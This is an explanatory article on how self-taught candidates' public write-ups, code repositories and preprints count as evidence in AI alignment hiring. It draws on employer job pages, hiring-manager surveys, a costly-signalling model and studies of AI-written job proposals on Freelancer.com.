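# Public write-ups and code repositories as evidence of ability in AI alignment hiring

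## What is a public portfolio in alignment research, and where does it enter the hiring process?

AI alignment research is the technical work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and of finding out when they do not. Most of it is empirical. Researchers run experiments on existing models, which takes a lot of programming. A smaller part is theoretical and consists of proofs, formal definitions and arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. Employers include AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI; non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research; the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI); and university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

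The field is small. *AI safety technical research*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, estimated that about 300 people worked in it in 2022 (range 76 to 536). It has grown since. MATS, a research programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, reports that more than 500 researchers have taken part since late 2021. 80,000 Hours also divides the jobs into two kinds. Research leads propose projects and set direction, and most have a PhD. Contributors carry out the projects and above all need to program well.

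Self-taught candidates learned alignment from online courses, papers and their own projects, without a supervisor or employer in the field who could vouch for them. They often have a good degree in another subject. One applicant, who describes the process in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, won a place with OpenAI's safety team in 2026. They had just finished a degree in mathematics and computer science and had written papers in mathematics and automated planning, but their CV showed no machine-learning experience.

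A candidate in this position can offer a public portfolio, meaning posts, explanations, code and papers that anyone can read and that the candidate presents as evidence of ability.

### The forms of public work

A portfolio usually consists largely of write-ups, which are reports of research projects in the form of forum posts, blog posts or papers.

An original forum post presents a result or argument that the author believes is new. Senior researchers write them as well as beginners. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains why Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which studies the internal workings of models, moved from trying to reverse-engineer them to more practical goals. Nanda had described the change in two blog posts the day before.

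A distillation explains existing research clearly and claims no new result. *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers* is a large example. One of its two authors describes in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* how the work ran from August 2020 to the following April. (The 70 summaries are the distillation; the opinions go beyond it.)

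A replication repeats a published experiment, normally by rewriting the code from the paper's description and checking whether it produces the same numbers. 80,000 Hours points to the blog Amid Fish, whose author reproduced a deep reinforcement learning paper and wrote up the lessons. 80,000 Hours advises people who do this to put their code online or blog about their progress, since they will later need to prove that they did the work.

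A software tool is code that other people can use for their own research. Fellows at Anthropic built and released one that traces some of the internal steps a language model takes to reach an answer, and researchers elsewhere can run it on other models. Those fellows had mentors and a computing budget. A self-taught candidate's tool will usually be more modest, such as a small library that runs a standard test on any model.

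The last two forms are workshop papers and preprints. A workshop paper is short, often covers a single experiment, and is presented at a specialist meeting attached to a big conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. Reviewers read it less closely than a paper for the main conference. 80,000 Hours estimates that getting into a top-20 machine-learning PhD programme takes roughly one first-author workshop paper plus a third-author paper at a major conference. A preprint is a paper posted publicly before peer review, or without ever seeking it. The 2026 MATS applicant's first-author paper on planning existed only as a preprint.

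These forms overlap a good deal. One experiment can produce a code repository, a preprint and a forum post summarising the preprint, so three links on a CV may all come from one piece of research.

### Where people post, and what karma and stars count

LessWrong is a public discussion forum about reasoning, with a strong interest in AI alignment. The Alignment Forum is a narrower site that the same team built on the same database. According to its *Welcome and FAQ*, everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, and members can promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. Membership is hard to get. An older help page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, put the number of people who could post directly at 50 to 100. In a reply in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, an administrator wrote that the team turns down nearly all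 applications and prefers to invite people. The administrator was answering a complaint from the person who co-wrote the 70 summaries, whom the moderators had refused.

A newcomer posts on LessWrong and hopes the post will be promoted to the Alignment Forum. A post there gives an employer a little more information than one on LessWrong alone, because someone in the field either admitted the author to the forum or selected the post.

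The EA Forum belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them worry about AI. Anyone can post on the forum, which is open to everything from quick ideas to polished research, so a post there is not in itself evidence of quality.

Preprints mostly go to arXiv, a free archive of scientific papers. Its moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarship, but they do not peer-review it. Code goes to GitHub, which hosts repositories (folders of code) with a dated history of every change.

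Karma on the forums is the weighted sum of readers' votes on a post. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, an ordinary vote is worth one or two points, while a "strong" vote is worth 1 to 16 depending on the voter's own karma. A reader with 1,000 karma can give six points with a strong vote, so five such readers can add 30 points to a post, as much as 30 newcomers casting one ordinary vote each. By default, an author's own strong vote also counts towards their post's karma.

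Voters are meant to vote for what they would like to see more of, not for whether a result is correct. The EA Forum lets readers register agreement separately, and this does not change an author's karma. GitHub stars are an even cruder measure. Each account can star a repository once, as a bookmark, and most people who do so have probably never run the code.

### The stages of selection, and who opens the links

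Several employers publish their selection stages. The four examples below come from Apollo Research (*We're hiring*), a company that tests models for scheming and deception; METR (*Careers*), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own; UK AISI (*Careers*); and Epoch AI (*Our Hiring Process*), a group that studies trends in AI.

| Employer | First screen | Tests | Interviews and trials |
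|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | CV and a few application questions, then a 30-minute call | Take-home task of 2 to 2.5 hours | Usually three of 60 minutes, then 60 minutes with leadership |
| METR (some or all of these) | Code screen | One or more take-home tests | Technical and behavioural interviews; in-person trial of about two days |
| UK AISI (technical roles) | CV and short written statement | One or two skills assessments | Two to four, one of them with leadership |
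| Epoch AI | Anonymised answers, then CV | Screening task of 20 minutes to a few hours; later a paid one of 5 to 10 hours | One round, with one to three staff |

Public work is most likely to matter at the first screen, when the reader is deciding whether an applicant is worth a test or a call. A link lets the reader check claims made in the CV. Apollo's advertisement, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, invites applicants to link to relevant work samples, and Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* tells them to put such work at the top of the résumé. Neither employer publishes how long its reviewers spend on an application. A few minutes is a sensible guess, which would leave time to open one or two links and skim them.

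Sometimes nobody opens a candidate's public work during initial screening. Epoch AI filters on anonymised answers before anyone looks at a CV, so a well-known post cannot help its author at that stage. Apollo's general application page, *Expression of Interest*, mentions AI tools that help screen CVs, though people make the final decisions.

The next step is usually a work test, in which the employer sets a timed task that resembles the job. Graders mostly don't consider the portfolio at this stage, because they are judging the new work. Epoch AI goes furthest by also grading its long assessment anonymously.

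Portfolios can come up again in interviews, when the interviewer already thinks the candidate may be good enough and wants to hear them explain and defend what they wrote. Apollo's 30-minute call goes over past accomplishments, and a recent UK AISI advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, lists a separate research interview before the technical assessment. Some candidates are unprepared for these questions. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recalls a Google DeepMind interviewer asking about a research proposal from the application that yeedrag had not thought about for a while. The 2026 MATS applicant had a similar experience with an essay. Both were application documents, but an interviewer can just as easily ask about a two-year-old forum post.

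Employers that use references and paid trials leave them until last. None of the four careers pages lists a reference check as a stage, but an employer may still call a reference before making an offer. A trial demands more of both sides than any other test. METR pays candidates for their trials and covers travel, subject to visa rules. During a trial the employer can watch the candidate work for two days, so old blog posts are unlikely to add much.

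### Jobs, fellowships and grants

Self-taught people apply for three different things, and the readers at the other end have different questions in mind.

An employer filling a job needs someone who can do particular work soon, and public work counts as a track record. The standard can be academic. The *Misuse Red Team* advertisement lists peer-reviewed publications at leading conferences and experience writing clean, documented research code as examples of what the Institute wants, though it does not expect one applicant to have them all.

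A fellowship is a mentored research programme from which alignment employers often hire. MATS runs for 10 to 12 weeks full time, and Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months. Reviewers are judging what the applicant could do with a good supervisor, so a rough but thoughtful project may be enough. MATS lists publications, blog posts and open-source projects as ways for applicants to show they can learn quickly and do research.

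Selection usually has two stages, according to a former MATS fellow in *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*. Applicants first pass the programme's own screening, then apply to individual mentors. The mentor stage matters for public work because mentors know the subject and can tell an interesting result from a dull one.

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of unconfirmed origin, suggests that no mentor read the work of nearly three-quarters of applicants for the summer 2026 round. It reports that a language model graded the first two stages for about 2,200 applications, that roughly 600 people went on to the mentors' own review, and that about 120 received offers. The number of offers, at least, looks right, since it matches the size of the cohort that MATS announced and is 5.5% of applicants, within the 4–7% that MATS gives as its usual rate.

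Fellowships also differ a lot. yeedrag applied to seven programmes and spent between 3 and 22 hours on each. Four set a coding test and three asked for references. Astra, one of the seven, gave applicants five hours to form hypotheses on a set topic, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. Fellowships tend to ask for references earlier than employers do. MATS contacts referees during selection and sends them its own questions, and Anthropic's fellowship includes the reference check in the initial application, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Early reference checks are awkward for applicants who have worked alone. This is one reason MATS recommends publishing, because people who read the work may later be able to vouch for its author.

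A grant funds a project without giving the recipient a boss, and the main document in the application is the proposal. Individuals can apply to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026. It typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 and describes its funding as "tolerant of failure". According to the Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* page, technical advisers evaluate strong proposals, and the institute may follow up with written questions or a short call. UK AISI also funds outside research, and *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists independent researchers among the possible applicants. Its funding decisions depend partly on the amount, the length of the project and the applicant's organisational status.

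Neither the Foresight page nor the guidance mentions a timed work test. A funder who has never met the applicant has to judge from the plan and the applicant's finished work, so earlier public work probably matters more to a funder than to an employer, who can set a test. The funder also has a narrower question to answer, which is whether the applicant will complete the project without supervision and report honestly on how it went.

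## What do alignment employers say about public work?

Alignment employers mostly encourage candidates to publish. But when they explain how they choose between good candidates, they talk more about their own tests and whether someone they trust has worked with the person.

Three organisations have asked groups of employers what they want. Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd ran a survey for 80,000 Hours, which Barnes (2025) summarises in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*. MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed employers and funders about hiring. BlueDot, which teaches introductory courses on AI risk, talked to hiring managers and summarises those conversations in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*.

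| Source | Who answered | When | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes | 38 people running organisations that work on making advanced AI go well | A few months before September 2025 | Response rate; how many people gave each answer |
| MATS Research | 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders | Last quarter of 2025 | How many people gave each answer |
| BlueDot | More than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications | Undated | Exact number; which employers took part |

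None of these samples is random. MATS Research chose organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and John Teichman alone conducted the interviews and wrote the report. He calls the result a synthesis of impressions and warns that the findings on governance jobs are based on fewer interviews. Thirty-eight leaders is a good number for such a small field, but the report doesn't give the number who recommended publishing, which could be eight or 30.

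### The encouragement to publish

Barnes reports that the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey strongly recommended working in public. Their suggestions included projects, blog posts, comments, videos and useful tools built with AI. Barnes explains that employers need to know whether a candidate can do the work and is proactive, energetic and reasonable.

A year of sensible forum comments would show that someone is reasonable and persistent, but not that they can train a model or debug an experiment. Applicants for research jobs can only show those skills through research.

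The survey also covered far more than research. When Barnes and Todd asked which people were hardest to find, the leaders named chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the AI field. The list includes no researchers, so some of the enthusiasm for publishing may come from leaders who were thinking about other jobs. The title refers to hiring managers, but Barnes describes the respondents as people who run organisations, and the head of a large organisation may not have read CVs for years.

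Of the big AI companies, Anthropic gives applicants the plainest instruction, which is to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of the résumé. The company says it cares about what people can do, not where they learned it. According to Anthropic, about half of its technical staff had no previous machine-learning experience, and about half have PhDs. Some employees never went to college.

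The two halves can overlap, since a physicist with a doctorate may never have trained a model. The figures show that people are hired without a background in machine learning, but not that blog posts got them the job, because many could have had ten years of software engineering experience. Advice on where to put something on a résumé also reveals little about how much it counts with employers.

UK AISI's Model Transparency team studies whether safety tests still work when models can recognise a test or hide their reasoning. In UK AISI's job advert *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June 2026, the team required every applicant to have a track record of relevant, high-quality work, shown through technical publications, blog posts or other publicly visible contributions.

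That is about as favourable as a job advertisement gets for someone with a strong blog and no papers. For its misuse team, UK AISI mentioned peer-reviewed publications but not blog posts, which is less favourable to the same person. Criteria can therefore differ between teams at one employer, so candidates need to read each team's.

Apollo Research seems to value building things more than writing about them. In *Careers at Apollo*, it asks for a "record of authorship that speaks louder than credentials", and the examples are code the candidate has shipped, systems they have owned and programmes they have built from scratch. Much of that could be private work for a previous employer. Apollo also values research contributions from outside academia, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).

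In its advertisement for researchers who test models, Apollo Research welcomes self-taught candidates and requires no formal background or industry experience, but it does require experience designing and running experiments. A self-taught applicant without a job in the field would have to get that experience from their own projects or a fellowship.

The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot wanted people who could lead their own work from the start, and a few impressive projects could serve as a track record in place of years of professional experience. This is encouraging for self-taught candidates, but a few projects won't be enough to match BlueDot's sample profile of a research lead, which describes a recognised expert with publications and collaborations. BlueDot built its profiles by combining what several organisations told it and presents them as illustrations, so a single employer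 may not want everything in a profile.

### What a three-month project adds

In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn, who started Apollo Research, made the most concrete case for public projects. Hobbhahn had applied for alignment jobs the year before and had since conducted perhaps 70 to 100 interviews as an employer.

Hobbhahn imagines two candidates for a job in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Both have a decent background in machine learning and share the organisation's mission. Candidate A has interesting ideas for projects, while Candidate B has good ideas and has also spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code. Hobbhahn thinks this difference matters hugely to the employer, even though three months is short compared with the roughly five years of education the candidates have in common.

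The employer can judge B's research skill from actual research. B probably enjoyed the project, since B applied to do more of the same work. B also finished it and wrote a report, which suggests productivity and some endurance. B has already had three months of practice, so B should be useful sooner.

The extra practice would help B even if B had never published the code. Publication matters because it lets an employer check the work. But the comparison somewhat favors public work, because A offers only ideas. An employer would find it harder to choose between B and someone with a private project and an excellent reference from its supervisor. Hobbhahn's example doesn't resolve that choice, and it is only a thought experiment.

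Hobbhahn also drew on personal experience. Several people and organisations had been in touch to suggest a job or ask for help with a project, and almost all mentioned one of Hobbhahn's blog posts. A work test can't prompt this kind of contact, because only people who have already applied take it. But people whose posts brought no such messages are less likely to write about the experience.

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind interpretability team mentioned earlier, went further in 2025 and told newcomers that public research is their best credential. Nanda argues that a hiring manager has to choose someone with little information while every applicant tries to look like the perfect fit, so the manager needs evidence that is hard to fake. If the research is good enough, Nanda thinks, interviews may only need to rule out serious problems and confirm that the candidate can write code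 and run experiments. Nanda, who has no PhD, thinks it doesn't matter whether the candidate did the research in a famous PhD programme or alone.

This advice has two limits. Nanda was writing for people who want to enter interpretability, which Nanda considers unusually easy to learn alone because experiments are quick and need little computing power. Someone who wants to study how companies train their largest models can't as easily run a small version at home. Nanda also values strong references from trusted people, particularly as evidence that a candidate is productive and conscientious, qualities that are hard to judge in an interview.

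Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team doesn't ask for public research in its recruitment notice, *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026). The team says it especially wants agency, teamwork and commitment to the mission. It screens applicants on their CV and a short note, with one paragraph on why they are a good fit and one on why they want the job.

Public work could still help. Farquhar and Shah ask applicants to highlight anything on their CV that is directly relevant to what the team wants, and a finished independent project is decent evidence of agency. They find commitment to the mission especially hard to judge from a CV, so applicants whose previous jobs were unrelated to extreme risks from AI have to explain why they want to change direction. An essay they wrote about those risks two years ago would probably make that explanation more believable.

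### Why employers trust references more

The interviews by MATS Research are less encouraging for people who work alone. The interviewees relied most on having worked with the candidate themselves, or on a strong endorsement from a colleague whose standards they already knew. They considered this much richer evidence than credentials, job interviews or even publications.

Organisations look for people who will need little supervision, which MATS Research attributes to a shortage of senior researchers. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, and more money doesn't quickly produce more senior researchers. Organisations also fear hiring mistakes, because a struggling junior takes up senior researchers' time, which is what they have least of.

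In a reference, a supervisor can say who had the idea for a paper and how often the project had to be rescued, which a reader usually can't tell from a paper with four authors. But a reference from a stranger doesn't help much, and one complaint in the MATS report is that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some organisations wanted mentors to write a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering speed, communication, independence and research taste, which means good judgement about which problems to work on.

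Independence may be the only item on that list where solo work has an advantage. Some of the organisations told MATS Research that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. An unsupervised project by a self-taught candidate avoids this problem. But the employer still has to believe that the candidate made the important decisions, and a coding agent may now have made some of them.

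The 80,000 Hours survey and the MATS interviews don't really contradict each other, because they asked different questions. 80,000 Hours asked how people could improve their chances of a job, while MATS asked what holds hiring back, and its interviewees described the evidence they would most like to have. Anyone can start publishing this week, but a self-taught candidate can't get a trusted reference on demand. Publishing may eventually lead to one.

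AI is also changing what employers want evidence of. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS Research that how they work had completely changed in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build whole features unaided. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents because they noticed badly designed code and corrected it. Junior engineers often accepted what the agent gave them, which led to tangled code that someone had to rewrite.

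MATS concludes that automation may raise the standard expected of people. At the time, employers still strongly preferred researchers who could quickly run experiments on an established research programme. They expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for this work and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked the predictions in its 2024 report, so these forecasts are best treated as informed guesses.

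Some employers were already hiring this way in 2026. UK AISI required applicants to its Model Transparency team to be able to direct AI agents and check the quality of the agents' work. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar and Shah allow coding agents in every engineering interview and expect most candidates who refuse to use them to fail. A portfolio that only shows that a candidate can get code to run will impress these employers less than one that shows good choices about what to test.

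### Research jobs

Public work resembles the job most closely in research roles, but employers vary a lot in how much they ask for it. For its *Researcher, Misalignment Research* role, OpenAI wants senior people with at least four years of experience in related safety or security work and a strong research record, which can consist of publications, open-source projects or "high-impact internal work". Counting internal work that outsiders have never seen helps people who already work at an AI company, but not those who are self-taught.

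A second OpenAI advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, has no such line. It asks for practical experience of training, evaluating or debugging large models and a strong record of technical problem-solving. Competitive programming, mathematics contests and rigorous research projects count towards that record. A self-taught mathematician with contest medals might do better here than someone with a dozen thoughtful essays.

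OpenAI's *Interview guide*, its general advice to applicants, describes the company as "not credential-driven". OpenAI is interested in people who are not yet specialists but have shown they can learn a new field quickly and produce results. Public work by someone who was new to machine learning a year ago could show this, although OpenAI doesn't specifically ask for it. Applicants also have to pass skills tests, and recruiters may ask for references after the final interviews.

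METR tells applicants in *Member of Technical Staff, Research* (March 2026) that it evaluates them "primarily through work tests". It wants researchers who can write great papers and notice subtle weaknesses in a method, so a careful write-up would be relevant evidence. But METR does not mention portfolios in the hiring process on its careers page.

Redwood Research publishes three hiring criteria: a deep interest in AI safety, good communication and collaboration, and, for technical jobs, experience in machine learning and software engineering. It doesn't mention public work. It suggests that people who want a fellowship apply to MATS or Astra, where they would work with researchers who could later vouch for them.

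Most of these employers will probably consider public research if a candidate has it, but few seem to require it. These omissions are only weak evidence that an employer doesn't value such work. Redwood's whole list is very short, for example, and a hiring manager there might still be delighted by a good replication.

### Engineering jobs

When hiring engineers, employers care more about working software than about essays. Apollo Research wants production-grade engineering, meaning code that other people can depend on every day, and contrasts this with "academic scripting". A repository that reproduces one graph from one paper may be good research and still count as academic scripting.

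Open-source contributions help, but usually as an extra. UK AISI lists strong contributions as a useful signal for research engineers on its transparency team but doesn't expect every candidate to have them. In an advertisement for its fellowship, Anthropic requires fluency in Python but lists a record of open-source contributions among the things strong candidates "may also have".

Some engineering jobs are out of reach for almost anyone whose only evidence is a portfolio. METR (2026) asks for at least eight years of professional experience with cloud infrastructure from the engineer who will run the systems behind its tests. METR encourages people to apply even if their background isn't a perfect match, but a few weekend projects fall far short of that requirement.

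Public work is also difficult to use as evidence of ability for engineers who build safety methods into commercial models. These engineers might have to reduce a model's harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS Research, nobody can study this work properly outside the leading AI companies, and those companies mostly fill the jobs with engineers they already employ. An outsider's public project can therefore resemble the job only loosely.

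Anthropic distinguishes less sharply between engineers and researchers. Engineers have co-written all its papers, often as first author, and Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews. A self-taught programmer who hopes to do research there can therefore apply as an engineer without first building an academic record.

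### Operations and other non-research jobs

The advice to write in public is weakest for operations roles. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes Emily Marais's attempt to move into the field from freelance web design. People in the field use "generalist" loosely for anyone who specialises outside research and policy. Advisers repeatedly told Marais to start writing publicly to show commitment, clear thinking and initiative. Marais accepted that this made sense for a communications job but doubted that it was a good use of an operations specialist's time.

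Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, shared Marais's doubt in a reply. West would rather tell candidates to show clearly that they have succeeded at the kind of work they are applying for, and said this seldom involves writing. West added that success in generalist jobs can be hard to demonstrate, and that writing about recruiting might be one of the better ways to show skill as a recruiter. Marais then agreed that writing publicly is not bad advice for many people.

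This is one employer's comment on a forum, and only a few sentences long. As a rule, though, it fits the job advertisements better than the advice to publish does. Researchers who follow it will end up publishing anyway, since a successful research project normally produces a write-up. An event organiser should be able to point to an event that went well. Marais had redesigned one AI safety organisation's events page and rebuilt another's website, which is better evidence of web design than any essay about AI risk. (Marais did both as a volunteer, and not everyone can afford to.)

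OpenAI's alignment team looks for much the same thing in operations. Its *Research Program Manager, Alignment* role requires at least four years in programme management, operations or similar work. Candidates must be able to write clear project plans and memos for colleagues, but OpenAI doesn't ask for published writing. For non-technical jobs, UK AISI uses a CV and interviews, sometimes with a presentation or take-home task, and recommends that candidates prepare to discuss their past careers.

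For policy jobs, MATS Research found that employers particularly wanted people with direct experience of government, because much of what matters there is hard to learn from reading. They considered working inside a real policy process far more valuable than doing a policy project on one's own. Communications is the exception among these jobs, since a candidate's published work can be a direct sample of what the employer would pay for. BlueDot's example of a communications lead has a public profile that reflects a record of high-quality content.

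West's comments also show why employers keep mentioning trusted references for roles outside research. West struggled to word a job advertisement that would attract highly skilled people and not just confident ones. West had considered asking for referrals from people who would apply the same standard. That works, West wrote, but it means not hiring from outside one's own circle.

### Stated preferences and actual choices

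Employers' stated preferences may not determine whom they hire. A careers page is partly an advertisement, and employers with hard-to-fill jobs have good reason to sound open-minded. METR tells applicants that it would rather review a larger pool than miss someone promising. An employer can easily say it welcomes blog posts, even if the person who screens the CVs rarely reads any.

Employers can also be wrong about why they hired someone. A manager may remember a new colleague's brilliant post and forget that the same person's CV listed a famous university. Hobbhahn thought that hiring in the field was mostly meritocratic. A MATS mentor who had screened many CVs replied that screening them was very noisy and that it was easy to rely too much on credentials. The mentor found their own ten-hour work task far more informative, and it led to places for many people whose CVs looked mediocre.

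Measuring how much public work affects hiring would require comparing offer rates for applicants with and without it who have similar degrees and references. None of these surveys or careers pages includes that comparison. Anthropic's figures cover only the people it hired. If half of the rejected applicants also had PhDs, having one made little difference, but if only a tenth did, it may have made a large one. Comparing offer rates would still not measure predictive validity, the link between a selection score and later performance, because employers can favor evidence that predicts performance poorly.

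Anthropic reports that more than 35% of past fellows on its safety programme went on to join the company full time. This evidence from actual hiring fits the MATS finding that employers like to hire people they have already worked with. The support is weaker than it looks, because the fellows had already got through a competitive selection and Anthropic might have hired some of them anyway.

Several of the people giving advice also run training programmes or recruit for them. BlueDot ends its summary by recommending its own free 30-hour course, which it says employers see as a strong signal of motivation. This claim has some outside support from the 80,000 Hours survey, in which several respondents told Barnes that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach talented people enough about AI to get hired, though not for technical research. Hobbhahn took part in MATS and recommends it. Nanda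 mentors MATS fellows and invites readers to apply.

MATS Research has the most obvious interest in its own findings. It reports that employers most want direct collaboration and a reference from a researcher they trust, and a MATS fellowship offers a good chance of both. The finding may still be right, and MATS has better access to employers than most. But readers can reasonably put more trust in the parts of the report that are awkward for MATS, such as the complaint that three-month projects are often too short and the warning that fellows struggle to get jobs building safety into commercial models.

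## Why would public work tell an employer anything, and does it still when AI can produce it?

Employers can't see research ability in an application, so they infer it from links, degrees and references. Economists call this kind of observable evidence a signal. Signals can be hard to rely on because every applicant wants to send a good one.

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how employers can believe a signal, using education as his example. Even if a degree taught nothing useful for the job, employers could still do well by preferring graduates if able people found the degree easier to get, because then mostly able people would get one. This is called a costly signal, and it is informative because people with the ability can produce it more easily than people without it. Effort alone isn't enough, because if a research project took everybody 300 hours, finishing one would show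 only that the author had 300 hours free.

### A project that costs 100 hours or 400

Suppose that a project good enough to impress an employer takes a strong researcher 100 hours. A weak researcher needs 400, because they choose the wrong experiment, misread the result and have to start again. Suppose also that the better chance of a job is worth 250 hours of work to either of them. (This is the value of the improved chance, not of the job. If the project raises the chance of an offer by ten percentage points, the job itself has to be worth 2,500 hours.)

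The strong researcher does the project because it leaves them 150 hours ahead, while the weak researcher doesn't because it would leave them 150 hours behind. An employer who sees a good project can therefore conclude that its author is strong, without having to trust the author's own claims.

If AI cuts the time a project takes to 20 hours for the strong researcher and 60 for the weak one, publishing gains them a net 230 and 190 hours. Both therefore publish, and the employer can no longer use the project to tell them apart. The strong researcher is still three times as fast, but the employer sees only the finished project. For the signal to work, the value of the better chance has to lie between the two researchers' times, and 250 hours is now far above both. Strong researchers still have to spend their 20 hours, because an applicant without a project would now look worse than everyone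 else.

Employers can respond by asking for larger projects. If the hours needed grow in proportion to a project's size, one five times as big would take the strong researcher 100 hours and the weak one 300, so 250 hours would again fall between them. This may be part of what employers meant when they told MATS that automation could raise the standard they expect.

The strong researcher has to spend more time to stand out than before, though. To keep weak researchers out, the project has to take them at least 250 hours. When they were four times slower, that project took a strong researcher about 63 hours. When they are three times slower, it takes about 83. If AI made everyone equally fast, a strong researcher would have to spend all 250 hours to stand out, and would gain nothing by it.

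So a lot depends on whether AI narrows or widens the gap between strong and weak researchers. It narrows the gap if it supplies skills the weak researcher lacks, and widens it if it mostly helps people who already know what to ask for. If the work came to take a strong researcher 20 hours and a weak one 300, the signal would be as clear as it was before AI. Some employers described a widening gap in software engineering when they told MATS that senior engineers got much more out of coding agents than juniors did, but nobody has measured the gap for alignment research.

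Research also differs from the useless degree in Spence's example because it gives the author practice and is a sample of the work the employer wants done. A reader who checks the experiments properly can learn something about the author even if the project took little effort.

### How many of the good projects come from strong applicants?

In practice, some strong applicants never find time for a project, and some weaker ones produce a good one through luck or help. An employer therefore needs to know what share of applicants with a good project are strong.

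In a hypothetical pool of 400 applicants, 20 are strong. Before AI, 60% of the strong applicants and 5% of the rest have a good project. After AI, those shares rise to 90% and 30%.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants with a good project | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Other applicants with a good project | 19 of 380 | 114 of 380 |
| Total with a good project | 31 | 132 |
| Share of them who are strong | 39% | 14% |
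| Share of those without a project who are strong | 2.2% | 0.7% |

These figures are illustrative, since no alignment employer publishes the real ones. In this example, the project still helps the employer after AI, because 14% is nearly three times the 5% it would get by picking applicants at random. But the employer now has 132 projects to read instead of 31, and six out of seven come from people it doesn't want.

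The share falls only because AI also helps weaker applicants produce good projects. If AI had helped only the strong applicants, so that 90% of them had a good project but still only 5% of the rest did, the share would have risen to 49%. Not having a project also becomes stronger evidence against an applicant. An employer that ignored everyone without one would have missed eight of the 20 strong applicants before AI, but only two afterwards.

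Nanda's argument for hard-to-fake evidence fits this arithmetic. Evidence is hard to fake when few weak applicants can produce it. When the share who can rises from 5% to 30%, the employer's chance of getting a strong researcher falls from 39% to 14%. Nanda's advice to publish, from September 2025, depended on that share staying low, and it may have risen since.

### What happened to job applications on Freelancer.com

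Economists have studied how AI affected a simpler signal, the written job application. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short tasks and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent on the proposal.

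Before language models were common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored helped a worker's chances of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower, a large difference on a site where bids in the sample ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to favor better-tailored proposals because they came from workers who had put in more effort, and those workers were more likely to finish the job successfully.

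After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person they hired would complete the work. Among proposals written with the hiring site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to come from applicants who had put in less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then built a version of Spence's model, fitted it to data from before language models, and simulated the same market as if written proposals gave employers no information about workers' ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%.

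The 19% and 14% are simulated results, not observed changes in who got hired. Workers' ability was also estimated, from how much they bid and how much effort they put into applying, rather than tested. Part of the effect comes from price, because better workers on the site tended to charge more and lost out when employers had little else to judge by. Alignment employers don't usually choose the cheapest applicant, so that part should be smaller for them.

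Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what employers on Freelancer.com did. In April 2023 the site launched a tool that wrote a proposal in one click, and offered it only to workers on its more expensive membership plans. The economists could therefore compare workers with and without access, before and after the launch. Their data covered 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Employers couldn't tell who had used the tool.

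Workers who used the AI writing tool sent proposals that were about 1.3 standard deviations better tailored. Those who had previously written the most generic proposals improved the most, so the tool narrowed the gap between good and bad writers. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%. It also fell for proposals written without the tool, so workers who wrote their own lost some of the benefit of tailoring them. Experienced employers adjusted more than inexperienced ones.

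Employers instead relied more on the site's reputation score, which summarizes a worker's past jobs and reviews. The correlation between a worker's score and hearing back from an employer rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues note that this may favor established workers over newcomers. They found no change in how many people employers hired overall or in how much employers paid, though their data end less than five months after the launch.

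Past work may not have been a good replacement for the proposal. Galdin and Silbert estimated that everything else an employer could see about a worker, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. If that is roughly right, when proposals stopped working as a signal, employers turned to one that was hard to fake but not very informative.

### Is a research project more like a cover letter or a work history?

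Public work can arguably serve as a work history for a self-taught candidate. A write-up reports what the candidate has already done, and a skilled reader can check whether the experiment supports the conclusion. The same reader can't check a cover letter's promise to work hard.

The reputation score on Freelancer.com depends on reviews from clients who paid for the work, whereas candidates choose what goes into their own portfolios, and usually nobody has paid for any of it. A software tool that other researchers rely on is somewhat similar to those client reviews as evidence. A blog post with a few friendly comments is closer to the candidate's own account of their ability.

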